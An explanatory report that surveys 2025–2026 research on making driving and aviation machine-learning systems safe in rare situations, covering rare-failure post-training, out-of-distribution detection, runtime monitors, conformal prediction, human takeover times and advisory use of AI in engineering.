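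The researchers chose test scenes in which baseline models tend to fail. Some of the improvement might have come from this selection, because a different model will often pass scenes that the first one failed by chance. But the model trained further on ordinary recordings also differed from the original, and it passed fewer scenes, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 15 percentage points.

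The scenes are less rare than the term "long-tail" implies. The original model failed in about one training scene in ten, and the 288 test scenes are 2.4 percent of the full test set. Waymo's search found unusual situations in only 0.03 percent of its driving. The experiment mostly measures improvement on moderately uncommon scenes that the original model handled poorly.

### Comparison with more driving data

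The researchers also trained models on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes without post-training. Performance on ordinary scenes improved steadily with more data, but gains on difficult scenes levelled off. A model trained on about 50,000 scenes and then post-trained with World Engine outperformed one trained on more than twice as many scenes without post-training.

The paper also extends the curve to estimate that matching the improvement would take about ten times as much ordinary data. One of its figure captions and the project's web page, *World Engine* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), give 14 times instead. Ten times 50,000 scenes is 500,000, almost five times the largest set the researchers used. Because the curve was already flattening, a small change in its fitted shape would greatly change the estimate. The direct comparison with twice as much data is much more reliable.

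Post-training took 11 hours, compared with 179 hours for the original training on eight processors. The 11 hours exclude the work of rebuilding and varying the scenes.

### Keeping ordinary driving intact

The model trained on synthetic replays had almost as high a pass rate as the one trained with the full method, but it made much less progress than the original model, and its plans in ordinary scenes got worse. It seems to have avoided some collisions by driving too cautiously, which can annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

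The full method avoided this loss. Its progress score was slightly above the original model's, and its score in ordinary scenes rose by more than three points. Adding varied traffic raised the pass rate by 11 points over practice without it, but lowered the progress score from 56.74 to 47.66. Practising among more hostile drivers probably made the model more careful, and the pass rate doesn't measure how much of that care was necessary.

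These results come from a single round of post-training. When the researchers repeated the process to correct the remaining failures, the model tended to become unstable. They think its 58.3 million parameters were too few to learn new corrections without disturbing earlier ones, which resembles the seesaw effect. They leave open whether a larger model would avoid the problem.

Another approach trains a model on unsafe paths without simulating new scenes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, search a library of about 16,000 paths for ones that are close to a human driver's but would be unsafe. A path qualifies if it is, on average, between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human path over four seconds and scores zero on an automatic safety test. They found at least one such path for 85.8 percent of their training scenes.

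The original training continues to pull the model towards the human path, and a new penalty pushes it away from the unsafe ones:

penalty = max(0, 0.9a − d)

Here a is the unsafe path's average distance from the human path, and d is its distance from the model's plan. If the unsafe path is 0.8 metres from the human path, the penalty applies only when the model's plan comes within 0.72 metres of the unsafe path. A plan that exactly matches the human path gets no penalty.

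Zhang and colleagues considered collecting the model's own failures instead, but its plans varied too little. Eight plans for the same scene differed by an average of only 2 centimetres. With the library, the model scored 40.4 on a set of hard scenes, a modest 4.1 percent more than the strongest comparable model. It also did slightly better on routine scenes, scoring 93.3 compared with 92.9 for the best competitor.

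The same scoring method selected the unsafe paths and graded these tests, so some of the improvement could come from learning to score well on that method rather than driving more safely. The method also assumes that other road users move exactly as recorded, whatever the car does.

### Learning from takeovers

When a driver takes control to prevent a crash, the recording contains both the model's mistake and a better response to the same situation. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a training method that uses such moments. A program predicts the danger over the next few steps and hands control to an expert when that danger passes a threshold. The driving model then learns from the expert's actions.

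Training gives more weight to an expert's action when it looks much better than the model's own choice. The weight is e^(V − W), where V is the estimated long-term value of the expert's action and W is that of the model's. The weight is 1 when the two values are equal, 7.4 when the expert's action is worth 2 units more, and 0.37 when it is worth 1 unit less. This reduces the influence of poor demonstrations, but it relies on value estimates that may be inaccurate in rare situations.

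Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on 100 short scenes based on Waymo recordings that they had kept out of training:

| Method | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC (standard reinforcement learning) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL (an earlier safety-focused method) | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE's average speed was about 5 percent lower than SAC's in both kinds of traffic, so slower driving can explain only part of the improvement. SAGE still had an advantage in the comparison, because it had an expert to learn from and the other two did not. Even SAGE's collision rate, the lowest of the three, is far too high for public roads.

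Tests with a small wheeled robot provide a fairer comparison. In four indoor obstacle courses, the robot reached its goal in all 80 trials with SAGE, in 70 with HG-DAgger, another method that learns from expert interventions, and in 47 with standard reinforcement learning. By the rule of three, 80 successes in 80 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 4 percent. The robot also moved at less than half a metre per second, around obstacles whose layout the researchers had copied in simulation.

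The robot sometimes improved on its expert. When an obstacle crossed the robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly. After repeated rounds of practice and training, the robot learned to pass behind it instead.

The expert was usually another trained program, not a person. In one experiment, the researchers switched the car to a route that was new to the learner, but the program that took over had already trained on it. When something truly unfamiliar happens on a real road, there may be no program that has already trained on it.

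Takeovers can also provide comparisons for training. Zhang and colleagues describe TakeAD, a method that turns records of expert takeovers into preferences between possible paths.

### Tests outside the training simulator

A model trained and tested in the same simulator may learn the simulator's quirks. Rebuilt scenes, for example, look less realistic when the car moves far from the recorded path. A model could learn to respond to these visual errors, which would help it in the test but not on the road. World Engine's improvement from 73.66 to 88.89 percent may be inflated for this reason, because the researchers rebuilt both the training and the test scenes with the same software.

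The researchers also applied World Engine to Huawei's driver-assistance system, whose model had already trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. They post-trained the model on one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones, then tested it in Huawei's quality-assurance simulator, which sends simulated sensor data to the computer used in production cars.

After post-training, collisions when another vehicle cut in fell by 45.5 percent in a set of 643 difficult cases, the largest of six improvements. In another set of 1,206 difficult cases, collisions at intersections fell by 24.1 percent, and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8 percent. Across 10,986 ordinary cases, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 percent and those with stationary objects by 20 percent. These results suggest that post-training can help even a model already trained on a great deal of driving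 data, without making it worse in common situations.

A percentage does not show how many collisions were involved. A fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5 percent, but chance could much more easily produce the first. The researchers acknowledge that their traffic model reproduces the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists less accurately, which fits the smaller improvement for these road users.

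On real roads in Shanghai, the post-trained model drove about 200 kilometres without a disengagement, which is when a human has to take control. By the rule of three, this excludes only rates above about one disengagement per 67 kilometres. The original model needed one safety intervention, when it failed to respond to a car merging into its lane. If both models had the same intervention rate and drove the same distance, a single intervention would be equally likely to occur with either. The road test therefore shows that the post-trained model can drive a real car, but provides almost no evidence that it is safer than the original.

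Zhang and colleagues tested transfer differently, by running their model without further training in a second simulator, HUGSIM, where its actions affect what happens next. It scored 30.6, compared with 27.2 for a similar model, DriveWAM. Its advantage therefore extended beyond the simulator and scoring method the researchers had used in training. But both scores are low, and neither simulator can show how the model would respond to real sensor errors.

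### Hazards absent from training

World Engine can rebuild only failures that appear in its recordings, so it cannot find problems with a road layout or kind of behaviour that no car in the fleet has met. The researchers can vary how other road users move around a recorded hazard, but this does not produce every kind of hazard. Their 288 test scenes come from different recordings but include familiar situations such as intersections, traffic lights and lane following.

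In *GAFT*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) directly tested transfer to a new kind of hazard by training models on one kind of obstacle and testing them on another. They collected 124 hazard pictures and 2,817 ordinary ones from 40 occasions when a small wheeled robot got stuck in a forest and a person had to free it. The obstacle was a long, pale fallen log in 29 cases and a short, dark piece of wood sticking up from the ground in the other 11.

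Four conventional methods started from a broadly pretrained vision network, used a loss that concentrates on difficult examples, and also trained on 20 altered copies of each hazard picture. The researchers measured performance with F2, a variant of the F1 score that gives more weight to finding hazards than to avoiding false alarms. The four methods averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 on pictures of the kind of obstacle they had trained on, but between 0.004 and 0.028 on the other kind, below the 0.042 expected from random guesses.

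The usual remedies for scarce data had therefore produced models that could recognise the familiar kind of obstacle but almost never raised an alarm for the unfamiliar kind. A developer who tested them only on familiar obstacles would have thought they were excellent.

GAFT adds a training stage before the model sees any hazard labels. This stage uses 15,223 pictures with depth measurements, collected by a different robot. It directs the network's attention towards nearby objects that rise between 5 and 50 centimetres above the ground, and limits how far the network moves from its original pretraining. The researchers then train a simple classifier on the few hazard pictures. In use, the robot needs only an ordinary colour camera.

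The average score on the unseen kind of obstacle rose to 0.376, a large improvement on the conventional methods. The model still found only 36 percent of the hazard pictures, though 75 percent of its alarms were correct. Results varied considerably between training runs, and the best run scored 0.570.

GAFT did better because the researchers supplied information about why the rover gets stuck, which the labels did not contain. This information suits both obstacles in the test because they rise above the ground. It would not help the rover recognise a ditch, because the extra training directs attention away from anything below ground level.

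## Recognising an unfamiliar case and handing it to a person

The forest robot would have been safer if it had recognised the second kind of obstacle as unfamiliar and stopped. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising during operation that an input is unlike the training data. The input may show a familiar object in new conditions, such as a pedestrian in fog, or a kind of object absent from the training data. Unfamiliar inputs only partly overlap with the inputs a model gets wrong. A good model may still detect the pedestrian in fog, and it may also make mistakes on a clear day.

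### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each label a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is its confidence, and the system raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass.

The probabilities have a weakness because they depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a model is trained to recognise only cars and trucks. If a dog scores −4 for truck and −9 for car, the model gives truck a probability of 99.3 percent, the same as for scores of 6 and 1. The probability reflects the dog's closer resemblance to a truck than to a car, but not how little it resembles either.

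Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested detection methods based on confidence and related scores on 14 image classifiers. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the methods also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. Some of the methods use the raw scores directly, so avoiding the conversion to probabilities does not solve the problem.

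A second method measures distance from the training examples. Inside a network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. For each known class c, engineers calculate the average feature list μ_c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features usually vary. The squared distance of a new feature list z from the class is then

d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of a known class, and counts a deviation as larger if the features seldom vary in that direction. The system raises an alarm if the distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold, such as one that 95 percent of familiar inputs fall below. But a network learns only the features that help with its task. When Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, it gave dogs much the same features as cats. The distance ranked a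 random dog image as less familiar than a random image from the known classes with probability 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing.

Engineers can also train several models from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. A common measure is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all labels are equally likely. If one model is 99 percent sure of a truck and another is 99 percent sure of a car, the disagreement is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two labels. If both give each label 50 percent, it is zero, because they agree that the picture is ambiguous. Engineers again set the threshold on familiar data. The blind spot is a mistake that all the models share. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, detection got worse as the training set grew, because more data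 made the plausible models agree more, even about unfamiliar objects.

The fourth method directly checks whether the system is within its operational domain by comparing measured conditions with written limits. A landing system might require the aircraft to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and its roll angle to be within 10 degrees. Engineers can inspect and verify such rules, but they cover only conditions that somebody listed and a sensor can measure. For example, a car can be inside its approved area, in good weather, and still enter a lane that closed an hour ago.

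### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The network made an error in 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the operational domain. The second flagged images with extreme values for brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. The third flagged cases where the network's internal features fell outside the ranges found in correct detections.

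The published figures give these rates when divided by the number of wrong and correct results:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal percentages in both columns. The domain and image checks were therefore barely better than chance at finding errors in this test, though a system may have good reason to reject an image outside its domain even when the network is right. The internal features were more informative. Using all three caught about half the errors, but Dario and colleagues consider the trade-off unacceptable for safety-critical use.

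They then corrupted the images. With medium defocus blur, the image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, including the 58 percent on which the network was right. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 percent of the errors. The domain monitor could not detect the corruption, because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged and the dataset had no weather measurements.

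Researchers disagree on whether combining confidence with feature-based methods helps. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-category classifier had an average confidence of 98.1 percent but an accuracy of 92.4 percent on the same sample. Feature distance ranked its errors less well than confidence did, and combining the two was worse than using confidence alone. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) instead looks for unusual values in the part of the features that has little effect on confidence. Combining this method with confidence matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, with the largest gains on natural changes in the images. The choice of features may explain the difference, and Shin and Kim's method also helps less where confidence already works well.

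A method's success on artificially corrupted data does not reliably predict its success elsewhere. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods of predicting how well a model will perform on 29 unfamiliar datasets. Some worked on artificial corruptions, but none worked across all the complex changes found in real data. A detector's success also depends on the kind of output the model produces. *CURE-OOD* (2026) applied detectors designed for classifiers to models that predict patients' survival, and in some settings the detectors ranked familiar patients as less familiar than unfamiliar ones.

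### Conformal prediction

A model can also express doubt by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction builds sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent:

1. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. For each example, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A bad prediction has a high score.
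3. They sort the scores and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 calibration examples, q is the 950th lowest score. If q is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2, so a picture with probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.25 for fox and 0.05 for cat gets the set "dog or fox". The new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among the calibration scores, so it has a 95 percent chance of being no higher than the 950th. This holds for any classifier, but only if new cases come from the same mix as the calibration set.

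The 95 percent is also an average over all cases. If a rare group makes up 0.03 percent of cases, the sets can miss the right answer in every rare case and still reach 95 percent overall by containing it in 95.03 percent of the others.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured a less extreme version of this problem with photographs of 1,081 plant species. For each photograph, the method gave a set of possible species. These sets contained an average of 1.57 species and included the right one 90 percent of the time overall. But for 421 species, the sets included the right answer no more than half the time.

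Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but for a 95 percent guarantee, any class with fewer than 19 calibration examples must then go into every prediction set. In the plant study, separate 90 percent guarantees produced sets with an average of 780 species, too many to help identify a plant. Ding and colleagues compromised by dividing each species' probability by how common the species is. The average set grew only to 2.57 species, and the number of badly covered species fell to 180. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) instead guarantees average coverage with every class counted equally, though a single class can still be covered poorly.

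The same problem appears in medicine. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) classified seven skin conditions. The overall guarantee held, but the prediction sets contained the right answer above the guaranteed rate for common moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. In a test on tissue slides, the guarantee failed at clinics whose images the model had not trained on. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it.

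A driving company cannot recalibrate for a hazard it has never recorded. Conformal prediction also builds its prediction sets only from the model's existing labels, so no set can contain the right label for a new kind of object.

### When most alarms are false

As in the earlier resampling example, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when only 0.03 percent of scenes are unusual. Suppose it catches 285 of the 300 unusual scenes in a million, or 95 percent. The share of alarms that are correct then depends almost entirely on how often it flags ordinary scenes:

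| Ordinary scenes flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,985 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22% |
| 0.03% | 300 | 49% |

Catching the remaining 15 unusual scenes would hardly change these percentages. About half the alarms will be correct only if the detector flags ordinary scenes about as rarely as unusual scenes occur.

A catch rate of 95 percent is also optimistic. The confidence methods that Li and colleagues tested caught fewer than 40 percent of unfamiliar images while flagging 5 percent of familiar ones. If a detector performed the same on driving scenes, fewer than one alarm in 400 would be correct.

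A car checks several images a second, so a 5 percent false-flag rate would produce almost continual alarms. Engineers can reduce them by having the system raise an alarm only after several suspicious images in a row. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that looks for a lasting change in the errors a car makes when predicting other vehicles' movements. A stricter threshold lengthens the average time between false alarms but also delays real ones. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 27 metres during each extra second of delay.

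Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off for a monitor that predicts danger directly, using a driving model's internal signals to estimate whether the planned path will come too close to another road user. On recorded drives, the monitor detected between 34 and 54 percent of dangerous episodes, depending on the driving model, when its threshold allowed one false alarm every two minutes. It detected between 71 and 84 percent when the threshold allowed one every 30 seconds. A usable car would need far fewer false alarms, but the test recordings lasted only 50 minutes, too short to measure a rate such as one an hour.

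### Slowing, stopping and backup controllers

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a minor response, such as slowing the car down. The car then has time to take more pictures, and the doubt may disappear as the car gets closer. Thomas Dietterich, quoted by Frueh, also wants an "outer loop" in which an organisation studies each novelty, collects more examples, and retrains and rechecks the system.

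Stopping the car has a greater downside, and how much it helps depends on the danger. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to the brakes in simulated dangerous scenes, and collisions fell from 63.9 to 23.7 percent of runs. With a stationary obstacle ahead, they fell from 36.6 to 0.6 percent. With a vehicle approaching head-on, they fell only from 85.2 to 55.6 percent, because a stopped car is still in the other vehicle's path. About half the moments in these simulations were dangerous, so the results are little guide to how much of a problem needless stops would be in normal traffic.

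Braking in response to a false alarm can be dangerous. In November 2022 a Tesla on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge moved into the left lane and braked abruptly from about 55 to 20 miles per hour, according to the California Highway Patrol. Eight vehicles crashed and nine people were hurt. The driver told police that the company's Full Self-Driving software was on. Whether or not the software did the braking, a false alarm could cause the same kind of crash. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

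Another response is to hand control to a simpler backup program that engineers can verify. A monitor checks each action the learned model proposes, and the backup takes over while it can still prevent an accident. Suppose the backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then needs 10 metres for the delay and about 33 for braking, so the backup must take over more than 43 metres before the obstacle.

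Engineers can prove that the backup will brake in time if they know where the obstacle is, but the proof doesn't help if the sensors or the perception model miss it. In Xiong and colleagues' test on recorded drives, between 11 and 21 percent of predicted collisions involved an object that the driving model had not detected. A backup with its own sensors offers more protection than one that relies on the same faulty perception data.

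### Bainbridge's argument about automation

The remaining response is to call a person, which is harder than it sounds. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why, mainly for chemical and other process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who see operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers "cannot think how to automate".

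Those tasks are often the hardest, and automation takes away the practice that would prepare people for them. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but this skill fades with disuse. An operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the process swing. Knowledge fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

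An operator also needs to know what is happening now. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called by an alarm may have to act within seconds.

Constant human monitoring is not a reliable safeguard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happened on the display. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person monitoring it has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right.

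She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), written in the same tradition, adds that designers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault, although procedures and automation depend on people's ability to adapt.

### How long drivers take to regain control

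Driving experiments have measured how quickly people take over from an automated car. In a typical study, the car drives itself while the person does something else, then asks the person to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that across 520 cases in earlier research, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from the request to their first deliberate steering or braking. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. A minority of drivers take much longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

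Drivers still need time to regain control after their first action in a takeover. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed 540 takeovers in two stages. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press a button to take over, and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 188 metres in those seven seconds. The slowest driver took 21.2 seconds to complete the second stage.

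Some cars have given far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations beyond their limits. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver who waited for the request would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

Drivers react faster when they have less time, but *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that they also steered and braked more violently and took over less well. Liang and colleagues found that more time helps only up to a point. If the request comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver needs and add a margin, but the car must then detect the problem early enough, which is difficult.

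### Why people miss rare targets

A person with plenty of time can still overlook the problem. Psychologists study this by asking people to search pictures for a target that is usually absent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in some experiments where 10 percent of pictures or fewer contain a target, untrained people miss at least 40 percent of the targets. The highest miss rates it cites, which are not typical, are 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for airport baggage screeners.

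Targets are much rarer in real searches than in most experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while laboratory searches usually have a target in half the pictures. Someone who reviews alarms from the detector with a 5 percent false-flag rate faces a similar task, because only about six alarms in 1,000 are real. Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.1 percent would save work and make real hazards a larger share of the alarms, which might help the reviewer miss fewer of them.

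People seem to miss rare targets largely because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time, recorded when their minds wandered, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If a reviewer says they looked at every picture, that is therefore weak evidence that no target was there.

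### Practice, test events, displays and remote staff

Simulator practice is the most direct answer to fading skills. Bainbridge thought that a simple simulator could teach how a plant generally behaves, but that learning to react fast requires a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. *Highly automated driving* found that drivers with more experience were more likely to take over without a collision, which indirectly supports practice. But working memory was a stronger predictor, and the comparison does not show that simulator sessions would have the same effect as years on the road.

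Planted test events have stronger experimental support. *Individual differences* describes seven attempts to reduce misses. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, increased detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the planted targets through the task instead. People searching for a rare letter T among Ls missed fewer targets when they were occasionally shown test pictures followed by feedback. When there were two possible targets, T and O, people improved most on whichever appeared more often in the test pictures. Eye tracking suggested that the tests drew attention to that target's features without making people search more thoroughly.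 A remote operator who practises on recorded pedestrians may therefore get better at noticing pedestrians but hardly improve at noticing an unfamiliar hazard.

Planting a false picture also differs from making the controls malfunction. Bainbridge warned against deliberately increasing computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

Better displays can shorten the time a person needs to understand a problem. Bainbridge suggested showing the range each measurement should be in. She also wanted automatic controllers to report unusual activity, because a controller that keeps compensating for a leak can hide it until it is too large to correct. The evidence she cites is mixed. One survey found only a correlation between clear, coherent information and lower stress among operators. In another study, computer assistance made performance worse, because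 operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's.

Remote specialists could address the lack of practice, because a few people who help a whole fleet may meet more unusual cases in a week than one driver meets in years. But they start each call without knowing what led up to it, and a team large enough for an average day can be too small when one rare event affects the whole fleet. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays and added to the congestion.

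## When AI should support engineers and leave the decision to them

Waymo's remote staff usually hear about a problem after a car has encountered it. In much engineering work, a person can instead make the decision from the start, while AI supplies information or proposals. This advisory use gives a qualified person a chance to catch an error before it does harm, but only if they can recognise it.

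### From finding information to acting alone

AI can find information, such as every report of a cracked weld in a certain kind of pressure vessel. It can propose options, such as three ways to repair the weld, or check an engineer's finished calculation for mistakes. It can act under supervision, for example by adjusting a valve while an operator watches and can intervene, or it can act alone.

Engineers want to use AI to check documents against each other because people can't compare them all. *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, estimates that thousands of documents can create tens of millions of pairs to compare. With 7,000 documents there are about 24.5 million pairs, and at one minute each a reviewer would need about 51,000 eight-hour days. ELISA aims first to have AI help people review software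 requirements, and later to have AI write them under human oversight.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, classifies aviation systems by how much authority the person keeps:

| Level | What the AI system does | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a choice between options | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that a person directs | Full |
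| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None |

At Level 2A, a system might continue an automatic landing while the pilot can still abort it. At Level 3A, one operator might monitor a fleet of drones and end a flight when an alert sounds.

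The boundary between advising and deciding is less clear than it appears in the table. EASA still classifies a system as Level 1B if the system shows the user only some of the possible options. If a program evaluates 40 repairs and shows an engineer three, it has excluded 37, and the engineer may never learn whether one of those was better.

American and European regulators also describe the higher levels differently. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot and shares tasks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) rules out calling AI a copilot, although AI may perform autopilot functions. The FAA is concerned that human-like language obscures who is responsible and leads pilots to expect human-like mistakes. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the two agencies' policies as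 complementary but different.

### The case for advice when tests are thin

The National Academies committee found that machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events". The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work has sharply limited the technology's benefits. When AI only advises, engineers can get some of those benefits sooner. They check each suggestion before acting on it, so they don't first have to prove that the program almost never makes a bad one.

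An AI check adds less protection if engineers check less carefully themselves. Suppose engineers find 90 percent of one kind of design error without help, and an AI checker finds 80 percent of the errors they miss. Together they find 98 percent. If the engineers come to rely on the checker and find only 70 percent themselves, the total falls to 94 percent, which is still more than the engineers originally found alone.

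Now suppose the errors are unusual, and the checker finds only 20 percent of those the engineers miss. If the engineers have become less careful and find only 70 percent themselves, the total is 76 percent, well below the 90 percent they found without AI. An AI checker can therefore improve the average result while making rare errors more likely to get through.

The National Academies committee is also wary of relying on a person to make an AI system safe. It notes that AI already advises doctors on medical images, with the doctor responsible for the patient. But it calls this arrangement "generally inconsistent" with many approaches to safety-critical systems, in which developers must show before deployment that a system is safe without human intervention.

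Five questions help to decide whether advisory use suits a particular task:

- How severe is the possible harm, and can anyone undo it? A wrong order for spare parts wastes money, while a wrong decision to restart a damaged reactor may be irreversible.
- Do the tests cover this kind of case? A thousand tests on ordinary beams provide little evidence about a new kind of roof.
- Can an independent layer catch the error? A pressure-relief valve works even when the software that controls the pressure is wrong.
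- Is there time for review? The reviewer needs time to understand the problem as well as to respond.
- Can the engineer check the answer without redoing it with the same tool? A second run may repeat the first run's mistake.

Limited testing and the risk of severe harm are reasons to keep a person in charge. But this adds little safety if that person has no time to review the AI's advice or no way to check it. The engineers then have to add independent protection, change the task or keep AI out of it.

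### A standard beam and an unusual structure

Consider a steel beam 8 metres long that rests on a support at each end and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre, including safety factors. An AI tool proposes a size for it. The largest bending moment in such a beam is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the length:

20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres

Dividing the bending moment by the strength of a common structural steel, 355 newtons per square millimetre, gives the section modulus the beam needs to resist bending, about 451 cubic centimetres. If the tool proposes a beam with a section modulus of 300 cubic centimetres, the engineer can reject it within a minute. Deflection and sideways buckling need further checks, which also have standard formulas. Advisory use works well here, and the tool may save time by trying many sizes.

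An unusual structure, such as a roof hung from a net of cables, is much harder to check. Its stiffness can depend on the tension in the cables, the wind load can depend on how the roof moves, and the cable forces can depend on the order of construction. No short formula covers all of this, and the tool may have few comparable structures in its training data. A collapse would also have severe and permanent consequences.

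Checking a difficult structure with only one model is dangerous even with conventional software. The concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord in August 1991, after a computer analysis underestimated the shear forces in some walls by 47 percent. The walls also had poorly anchored reinforcement. Repeating the analysis would have given the same wrong forces. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of 65 metres.

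An engineer working on the cable roof can still use AI to search for similar structures, list loads that the design may have left out, or suggest a different way to model the cables. The engineer can verify each of these separately. Judging whether the roof is safe to build, however, requires an independent analysis, perhaps a physical model in a wind tunnel, and a second engineer who did not see the AI's answer first.

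### Weeks to decide, or seconds

Plant maintenance usually leaves time for review. If an AI system detects unusual vibration in a pump and proposes an inspection, an engineer can look at the measurements, ask the operators what has changed, and open the pump. A false alarm wastes some labour and production time.

Advice to postpone an inspection needs more caution, even though the engineer has just as long to consider it. EASA's guidance includes the example of an AI system that plans corrosion inspections according to how an aircraft has flown. If the system wrongly recommends an early inspection, the inspectors find no corrosion and can report the error. If it wrongly recommends a later one, nobody looks at the metal until then, and the corrosion keeps growing. An operator could limit this risk by inspecting a random sample of aircraft on the old schedule and comparing the results with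 the AI's forecasts.

When an emergency leaves only seconds to act, advice works only if the person follows it almost automatically. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues similarly that, in cars, naming a human supervisor as responsible doesn't make the outcome safe, because of how long people take to respond.

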